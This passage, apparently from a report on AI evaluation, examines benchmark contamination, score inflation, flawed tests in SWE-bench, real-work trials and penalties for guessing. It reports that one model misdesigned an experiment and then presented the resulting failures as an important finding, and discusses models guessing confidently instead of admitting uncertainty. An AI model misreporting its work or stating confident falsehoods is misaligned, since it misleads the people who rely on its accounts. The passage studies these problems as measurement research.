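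Experiments with close copies support this concern. In *Soft contamination*, a later version of the paper on reworded benchmark items mentioned earlier, training on close copies of benchmark items raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, both on the copied items and on items from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form. Accuracy usually did not rise on related benchmarks. An audit that used only unseen items from the same benchmark would have made these gains look like a general improvement.

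Close copies of test problems are common in training data. The same researchers searched the training text of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found equivalents of 76 per cent of the test problems in one programming benchmark and all of those in another. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, describes how the company searched the data for the later stages of training and removed 20,671 samples that matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks it checked. These samples made up only about 0.09 per cent of the data, and included paraphrases and text that gave away how to solve a question. Nvidia removed them partly because developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, so an inflated score can lead them to keep the worse version.

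Removing the copies that a search finds may not be enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which also compares benchmarks to exam-driven schooling, points out that fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain and lead a model to the answer. Writing new items avoids direct copies, but *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written library records, claims only this benefit for its own new items.

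New problems can also be faulty. *GSM-Symbolic* added irrelevant details to word problems, and models' accuracy fell sharply. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat in March 2026 with three newer or well-known models. Accuracy fell again, but by much less once ambiguous problems were excluded. For example, if a problem mentions that two of ten apples are bruised and asks how many a shopper can use, a solver could sensibly leave out the bruised ones.

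### Practice questions that resemble a benchmark

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, compared practice on imitation questions directly with training on the test. They worked with models of several sizes under controlled conditions. As well as a baseline with no extra data, they trained models on the benchmark's own test items or on synthetic data (text produced by a program, usually another model) that resembled the benchmark without containing its items. They call this second kind of training "benchmaxxing". Each part of the experiment has a rough counterpart in schools:

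| Part of the experiment | Closest school practice |
|---|---|
| No extra data | Ordinary lessons |
| Synthetic data resembling the benchmark | Coaching with imitation papers |
| The test items themselves | Giving out the questions and answers |
| Held-out problems requiring the same capability | An audit test |
| Benchmark problems rewritten in a new setting | An audit test with unfamiliar contexts |

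Their Inflation Score measures how much the extra data widens the gap between accuracy on the benchmark, B, and accuracy on the held-out problems, H. If 1 marks the model with extra data and 0 the model without it, the score is:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

Suppose the model without extra data gets 50 per cent on the benchmark and 48 on the held-out problems, while the model with extra data gets 70 and 55. The gap grows from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 15 minus 2, or 13. Subtracting the original gap is necessary because the benchmark and the held-out problems may not be equally hard. Of the 20 points gained on the benchmark, 7 carried over. Reardon and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for American states when they subtracted gains on NAEP from gains on state tests.

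Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-adjacent data can inflate scores as much as training on the test items themselves. A developer can therefore keep every test item out of the training data and still report a badly inflated score. The finding is compatible with Koretz's view that coaching, unlike cheating, can also produce real gains, because two models with the same Inflation Score may have learned different amounts. A model that gains 13 points on the benchmark and none on held-out problems has an Inflation Score of 13, the same as the model in the example, but it has learned less.

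The researchers also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. A problem about sharing sweets among children might become one about dividing parts among machines. A model that has learned the arithmetic should do about equally well on both. The models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts specific to GSM8K.

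Model size also affects scores when the test items are in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models of 34 million to 344 million parameters whose training text contained different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and with the size of the model. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, so the experiment does not show how many copies it would take to affect a leading model's score.

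### Whether imitation questions can teach mathematics

Other studies suggest that some synthetic practice does carry over. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues compared ten ways of producing synthetic mathematics problems and found that data based on GSM8K and a harder benchmark, MATH, can improve results on competition-level problems. A student who does better on harder questions after practising on easier ones has learned some mathematics. This result may be consistent with the findings on reworded copies, because a new problem built from an old one can require a new solution, while a paraphrase has the same solution as the original.

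*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) questions whether scores rise because of resemblance to the benchmark. In its experiments with a small model, synthetic texts with no measurable similarity to GSM8K items raised GSM8K scores as much as more similar texts did. The paper measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

Thankaraj and colleagues found embeddings a poor way to detect benchmark-specific training. They had more success with gradients, which show how training on a text would change a model's parameters. Training on two problems about different subjects can change a model in nearly the same way, for example because the problems are solved in the same way. The texts that seemed unrelated to GSM8K might therefore still have provided relevant practice. They might equally have improved the model in general,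 and measuring their gradients could help show which explanation is right.

Thankaraj and colleagues also audited 46 models with publicly available parameters and saw patterns similar to those in their experiments. The audit is weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers did not control how those models were trained, and even the gradient method is imperfect.

### Models that write out the test

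There is direct evidence that some current models have been exposed to benchmark questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models on 20 benchmarks by giving each model a few solved examples and a question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out later questions from the same test with their answers, and in one case it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

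The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. By this standard, ERNIE leaked 80 per cent of GSM8K and 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 0.8 and 9 per cent. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked item as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items counted wrong |
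|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when scores are adjusted for leaked problems. But the adjusted average is a poor estimate of its ability, because it counts every leaked problem as wrong. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2 to 17.2 per cent, but only 19.9 per cent of the problems had not leaked. ERNIE therefore solved about 86 per cent of the unleaked problems and about 92 per cent of the leaked ones.

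If the unleaked items are typical and were not in the training data, ERNIE's true GSM8K score would be about 86, only five points lower than reported. Both conditions are doubtful. The model may have seen the other items without reproducing them exactly, in which case 86 is also too high. The leak is certain, but it could have raised the score by anywhere from a few points to a great many.

When benchmark questions leak into a base model's training data, they also affect research that builds on the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this contamination has made some reinforcement-learning results unreliable. Several studies had reported large improvements in reasoning from training with little or no outside supervision. If the base model has already seen the benchmark, such training may only make it better at recalling the answers.

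Finished models show signs of narrow preparation too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a comparison between 89 programming tasks and versions with altered requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. These falls are consistent with narrow preparation for the original tasks, although some alterations may also have made the tasks harder.

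### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems that software engineers had helped select from 1,699 in an earlier benchmark. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. A model sees the description of the bug and the code before the fix, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

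In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the problems and their fixes had appeared in models' training data, and many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI tested three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for prior exposure to the problems by using GPT-5 to prompt them for up to 15 turns about each one. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact code change. Claude reproduced a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

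These results show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI's best evidence that it did raise them is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting named "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had gained a setting of that name in about version 4.1. If all 31 successes depended on such prior knowledge, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score.

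OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The tests for 35.5 per cent required the repair to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description. The tests for another 18.8 per cent checked for features that were not in the description.

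The figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had struggled with. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

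Contamination and faulty tests are worse in combination. A good programmer who has never seen the repair will probably choose a different function name from the one the tests expect and fail, while a model that remembers the repair will pass. On such a problem, the score measures whether a model has seen the repair more than how well it programs. OpenAI compares this to sharing the questions and answers with students before an exam.

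### Why the gap between two benchmarks does not measure contamination

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's investigation found leaks there too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. SWE-bench Pro is also harder, so a model can score much lower on it even if it had never seen the older benchmark's problems.

A model can score lower on one benchmark than on another simply because the problems are harder. For example, a model that has never seen either benchmark might score 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on a harder benchmark. If a second model scores 80 and 50, its gap is also 30 points. If contamination had raised only the second model's score on SWE-bench Verified, its gap should be larger than the first model's. The Inflation Score accounts for the difference in difficulty by subtracting the gap of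 a model without the extra training, but outsiders rarely have an uncontaminated copy of a commercial model for comparison.

Flawed tests also affect the gap. If the older benchmark rejects more correct repairs than the newer one, its scores are too low, and the gap may look smaller than it should. Differences in procedure can affect the gap too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models run commands and edit files, the test environment, and the limits on how much text models could process. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, although the problems were the same. Comparing a score from the new set-up with a score on another benchmark from an older set-up would therefore partly measure the upgrade.

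The gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is easier to interpret because GSM1k's writers tried to make its problems as hard as GSM8K's. A small difference in difficulty could still account for a point or two of the gap.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached about 21 per cent.

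Chance cannot explain a rise of this size. The index has 240 projects, so the random error in a score of 41.3 per cent is about three points. Better guessing is also an unlikely cause, because an agent has to produce finished work rather than choose between options.

Developers may still have prepared their models for freelance projects like these. That would matter less than preparing them for a multiple-choice benchmark, because practising for a direct test usually means practising the work itself. Scores could still mislead if the models had seen these particular projects, or had learned what appeals to the judges but not to clients.

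A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent does not mean that the work became 16 times better, because the index counts only complete successes. Suppose each project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability p. Its chance of meeting all ten is:

p¹⁰

An agent that meets 69 per cent of the requirements would complete about 2.5 per cent of the projects, while one that meets 91.5 per cent would complete about 41 per cent. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in quality can greatly increase the number of completed projects.

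### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

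Some failures involved judgment that few benchmarks test. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that supplied a correctly designed experiment and asked only for the analysis could not have revealed this mistake. Such a benchmark would have construct underrepresentation, because the job includes designing the experiment.

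The choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the average low, so the average can understate how much of Epoch's work models can do.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

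Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, a gap that the index did not predict.

### Three explanations for the 17 points

If GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores are more inflated than Fable 5.2's, it should do worse on most work outside the benchmarks. The evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. GDPx is itself a benchmark, but its makers released it only in November 2026, so developers had little time to prepare for it.

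The two models could instead be good at different things, which a single index can hide. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on the software engineering index Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Which model has the higher average can therefore depend on how much weight mathematics and programming are given. Epoch's tasks, such as designing a clear graphic in the organisation's own style, may involve abilities that neither mathematics nor programming benchmarks cover.

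Luck may also have contributed, because averages over so few tasks are imprecise. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks would be about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

Different strengths seem the most likely main cause, because GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx. The 17 points are therefore good evidence that the index cannot replace a trial on an employer's own tasks, but they do little to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are inflated.

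### When experts' marks are not the goal

Even human experts' marks can be a poor substitute for the result that matters. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 language models transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and asked them to rate the teaching in seven ways. They compared the models' ratings with those of trained observers who had watched videos of the lessons, and with value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils learned in a year beyond what their earlier results and circumstances predicted.

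The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. The ratings of models that agreed more with the observers did not match the pupils' learning gains any better, and in many cases were more negatively related to learning. Hardy and Kim tried combining the models' ratings by giving more weight to models that did well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge, and by keeping only unanimous ratings. Both methods made the agreement with learning worse.

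Value-added measures are noisy, and they describe a teacher's whole year, while each model read only part of a lesson, so even an excellent judge could not have predicted them closely. But noise would normally weaken a relation without reversing it. The results are a strong reason not to use these models' ratings to decide which teachers help pupils most, even if the ratings resemble an expert's. A school that wanted feedback like a trained observer's could reasonably care more about that resemblance.

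### General ability and inflated scores

The evidence that general ability has risen is strong. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose by nearly 39 points in about a year, and Epoch found one task that a model could do well enough to take over part of it. Models have also had some recent successes on problems with no answer to memorise. For example, Anthropic reports that its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Developers choose which successes to announce, so such examples show what a model can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

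Mollick (2026) tried Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it close to expert level across most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in parts of many tasks. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it fits Epoch's results, in which models met most but not all of the criteria for a task.

There is also strong evidence that particular scores mislead, and it does not contradict the evidence of general progress. A model can improve at programming while its score on one programming benchmark rises by more than its skill does, as happened with mathematics in Texas in the 1990s. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's score clearly should not be taken at face value, although the model answered most of the unleaked GSM8K items correctly.

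Researchers could estimate how much of a gain is general by testing successive versions of a model on a benchmark and on matched outside tasks, with the same tools and time limits each time. As with state tests, a benchmark score that rises much faster than the score on the outside tasks could reflect inflation or a real improvement in something those tasks do not cover.

Testing a model on new problems in the benchmark's subject can separate those two causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes such a test in cybersecurity. The model had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, in case exposure to the older ones had affected the result.

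The same approach would work for a model that leads in mathematics but does poorly at office work. If it keeps its lead on new mathematics problems in unfamiliar forms, it is better at mathematics, and the benchmark is a poor guide to office work. If it loses its lead, the original score was inflated.

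## Rewriting questions and changing how answers are scored

New questions can expose an inflated score, but they are a poor check if they contain clues or errors, or if the scoring rewards guessing. Schools have long had rules for writing better questions, and some exams deduct marks for wrong answers. Benchmark makers have begun to try both methods, and to remove the answer options.

### Rules for writing a question

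One widely used list, which Marie Tarrant and colleagues applied to nursing examinations in 2006, has 19 rules. Several of them remove clues that a test-wise student could use:

| Rule | What a student could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Make every option fit the question's grammar | Choose "protest" in the item about Mr Brown, because nothing else completes the sentence |
| Keep the options similar in length | Choose the longest |
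| Avoid words such as "always" and "never" | Reject the options that contain them |
| Don't let the right answer share a feature with each of the others | Choose "before breakfast" without seeing the question |
| Make every wrong option plausible | Rule out the absurd ones and guess among the rest |
| Avoid "all of the above" | Choose it after recognising only two right options |

Other rules protect students who know the subject. A question should be clear, contain no vague words such as "mostly", and have only one right answer. Breaking these rules tends to lower scores, while leaving clues in the options tends to raise them.

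Some of the rules don't suit every test. A benchmark of how models handle long texts needs long questions, and "none of the above" can be a fair way to check whether a model notices that no option is right.

### Applying the rules to benchmarks

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used the 19 rules to audit 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They also surveyed 39 papers that introduced such benchmarks, and 23 per cent of these reported no quality control. Their toolkit uses language models to make three checks on each item:

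- **Contamination.** A program searches the web for the question and its answer, and a model judges whether the item itself appears in the results.
- **Shortcuts.** Three models answer from the options alone and guess what the question was. The toolkit flags the item if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question.
- **Writing.** Models check the item against each of the 19 rules.

The researchers compared the models' judgments with 8,042 human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best models' agreement with people was 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing flaws and 0.44 for contamination. The model that scored 0.53 for writing flaws scored only 0.33 for writing flaws in questions that educators had written for students.

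This makes the totals uncertain, because small error rates add up over 19 checks. If each check independently flagged 5 per cent of flawless questions by mistake, about a quarter of those questions would appear to break two or more rules, enough for educators to consider them unacceptable.

Even so, false alarms of that size cannot explain rates as high as those reported. Every sampled item in HellaSwag, the everyday reasoning benchmark, broke at least two rules, and in seven of the 12 benchmarks more than 90 per cent of items did. Benchmarks made from student examinations had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or programs, but their items appeared online more often, for instance in flashcards and on tutoring sites.

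Bad writing seems to lower models' scores. Ten models averaged 75 per cent on items with two or more writing flaws and 84 per cent on the rest. This doesn't prove that the flaws caused the difference, since it may also be harder to write clear questions about difficult subjects. For contamination, the averages were 78 per cent on items found online and 76 per cent on the others, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks models did slightly worse on the items found online. Shortcuts had no consistent effect.

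Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing flaws moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, a bigger change than usually resulted from removing the same number of items at random. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules. If a model tends to flag questions that confuse it, removing those questions will favour it.

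### Repairs that add new flaws

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which a language model wrote extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. Ten models averaged 79 per cent on MMLU and 63 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Part of this drop occurs because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. If a model knew 72 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 79 per cent with four options and about 75 per cent with ten.

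Some of the remaining 12 points may come from faulty options. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7 to 17 per cent, and the share with more than one right answer from 10 to 22 per cent. One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes. The official answer is "zero", but one of the options added as a wrong answer is "does not change".

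Similarly, GoldenSwag, a repaired version of HellaSwag, reduced the share of items with several right answers from 18 to 4 per cent, but the share with grammatical mismatches between questions and options rose from 68 to 79 per cent. These changes are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the same judges checked both versions.

Asking language models to rewrite the questions helped only partly. Three models rewrote TruthfulQA items (questions about common misconceptions) using a list of the items' flaws. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, but between 56 and 68 per cent of the rewritten items had a new flaw.

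### Marks off for wrong answers

A second kind of remedy leaves the questions alone and makes guessing less profitable. The usual school formula for a test with k options is:

Score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

With four options, each wrong answer costs a third of a mark, and a blank costs nothing. If a student has probability p of being right, her expected gain from answering is:

p − (1 − p)/3 = (4p − 1)/3

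This is positive only when p is above 1/4. The formula therefore rewards answering only when a student is more than 25 per cent confident, and a blind guess gains nothing on average.

In the earlier example of two students who each knew 60 answers out of 100, the formula gives the blind guesser 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number she knew. The student who ruled out two wrong options each time he guessed gets 80 − 20/3, or about 73, so he keeps his advantage from test-wiseness.

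The penalty also makes scores depend on willingness to guess. A third student who could rule out the same options, but left all 40 questions blank for fear of losing marks, would score 60, which is 13 marks less than someone with the same knowledge and skill.

Testing researchers knew long before language models that guessing makes test scores less reliable. Shuford calculated the effect in *How to Shorten a Test and Increase Its Reliability and Validity*, a report to the US Air Force on work from 1966 and 1967. Suppose students' knowledge is spread evenly from nothing to everything, and they take two 20-question tests. By Shuford's formulas, their scores on the two tests would correlate at 0.91 if nobody guessed. If half of all guesses succeeded, the correlation would fall to 0.71, and each test would need 80 questions to bring it back to 0.91.

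Shuford also showed that a test with no validity can give fairly consistent scores when some students guess and others don't. His remedy was to ask students how confident they were in each answer and score them on that.

If every model answers every question, the school formula lowers their scores but doesn't change their ranking. A penalty can change the ranking only if models may decline to answer.

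### Stating the confidence required

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring encourages models to state plausible falsehoods. They asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that guesses a date will occasionally be right, while one that says "I don't know" always gets zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might give less credit for it than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

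They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

At t = 0.25 the penalty is 1/3, so the school formula for four options is a special case. At 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at 0.9 it is 9. (At 0.75 it is 3, although the paper prints 2.)

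The threshold strongly affects which model looks better. Suppose a cautious model takes a test of 100 questions, gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 35. Another model answers all 100 and gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 25% (school formula) | 1/3 | 58.3 | 60 |
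| 50% | 1 | 55 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 45 | −20 |

The school formula still puts the guessing model ahead, because it only cancels out blind guesses. A hospital or law firm may need a much higher threshold. The formula also helps little with questions that have no answer options. A birthday has 365 possible answers, so the school penalty for a wrong date would be only 1/364 of a point.

The table keeps each model's answers the same at every threshold, but a model that could follow the instructions would decline to answer more often as the penalty rose. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the prompt to state the threshold. If it is hidden, a developer must guess how cautious to make the model, and no single choice is best for every benchmark. They also want established benchmarks to make this change, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

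### Whether models can follow the rule

A stated threshold works only if a model has some idea of how likely it is to be right and acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its confidence was low, even without a stated threshold. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave its answers. Confidence predicted whether the model would decline about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or the other factors they tried.

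A model that declines more often when unsure may still not follow the confidence threshold in the prompt. It might refuse whenever it is less than 40 per cent confident, whether the prompt sets the threshold at 50 or 90. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in openly available models, makes the same distinction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer at a threshold of 0.85 earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. It cautions that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure the model knows its own chance of success.

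Researchers can check for blind rule-following by removing the right option. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the prompt says that a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2, but none of the options is right. A model that detects this should always decline to answer. If one of the three remaining options were right, guessing among them would gain points on average at the two lower penalties and break even at the highest, so a model that assumes there is a right option has no reason to decline on expected score alone.

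Some AI research also uses the penalties for wrong answers found in school tests. One prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) states the 1/(k − 1) penalty and lets the model abstain. But major benchmarks have been slow to change. When Epoch AI released a new version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, nine months after Kalai and colleagues' paper, the prompt still offered one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer.

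Ordinary scoring matters more when developers also use it in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that if a model earns a reward only when its final number matches the key, no training example will push it towards admitting uncertainty.

### Taking away the options

Another remedy is to ask the question without answer options, so that a student can't use elimination. The school evidence suggests this helps with some problems and not others. Pupils in the 1991 audit did worse on a test that included open-ended questions, but that test also changed the format in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to those questions alone.

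Students can still guess when a question has no answer options. Shuford noted that a student who can think of only two possible answers to a fill-in question has an even chance of guessing right. Writing out an answer doesn't prove understanding either. Many of Mazur's students solved the circuit calculation, which had no options, with a procedure they had memorised.

Schools kept multiple choice mainly because written answers cost more to mark, and language models have lowered that cost. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models questions without options and used a second model to compare each answer with the official one, a method they call answer matching. This is easier for the grader than judging an answer without a key, because it doesn't have to solve the problem.

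They first tested it on MATH, a benchmark whose answers a program can check. The table shows how closely different methods' grades for one model's answers matched the program's, where 1 again means perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a small model | 0.97 |
| A much larger model judging without the key | 0.72 |
| Asking whether each option is right, one at a time | 0.43 |
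| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Most of the scoring errors in multiple choice came from questions the model got right with options but wrong without them. Checking the options one at a time gave an average of about 50 per cent, close to the correct 52, but often gave credit for the wrong questions. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that a method scores individual questions correctly.

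Chandak and colleagues then graded 800 answers by hand for each of two science and general knowledge benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. When recent models graded answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Without the multiple-choice options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 per cent, and the best model scored 60. Some model rankings also changed.

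Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost no more than evaluating them with multiple choice, even with a large model as the grader. Models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions because they often solved the problem first, then worked through the options if their own answer wasn't among them.

However, more than half of the questions were unusable without their options. For example, "Which of these is a noble gas?" has several right answers without the choices. The remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics, so the new benchmark covered a different mix of subjects. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the automatic grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the grader.

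### When the grader makes mistakes

An automatic grader can also fail on difficult answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems with its own grading model, Omni-Judge. They corrected the problems, set aside 247 that a grader could not check against a fixed answer, and graded five models' answers to the rest with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini.

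The two graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these answers and found that 14 involved errors in the benchmark. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 per cent of the time, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, it rejected a short formula that gave the same value as the long sum in the answer key.

The choice of grader changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini graded the answers. On the hardest problems, one model's score differed by 12 percentage points between the graders. This is consistent with Chandak and colleagues' finding that only recent models match answers well, but it means that a grader that works on ordinary questions needs to be checked again on harder ones.

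Improving the grader doesn't fix errors in the answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer listed four pairs but missed 9 and 2, which also work because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but the grader, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the key.

A model can also lose marks for a cautious answer. When a geometry problem was missing its diagram, GPT-5 asked for it and Omni-Judge marked the response wrong. Ballon and colleagues found that neither grader identified such problems as impossible to grade properly.

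### Open tasks need checking too

Programming tasks have no options to eliminate, but the hidden tests that serve as their answer key can be just as faulty as one for a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and then recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that recommendation, estimating that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

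An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

Some flaws lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they fail good solutions. Others check too little and pass incomplete ones. The engineers found this second problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents found.

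The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be valid solutions to badly described tasks, but others may be incomplete repairs or lucky guesses about what the hidden tests required.

FrontierMath contains errors even though mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems and assumes an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. It concludes that about 20 per cent of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

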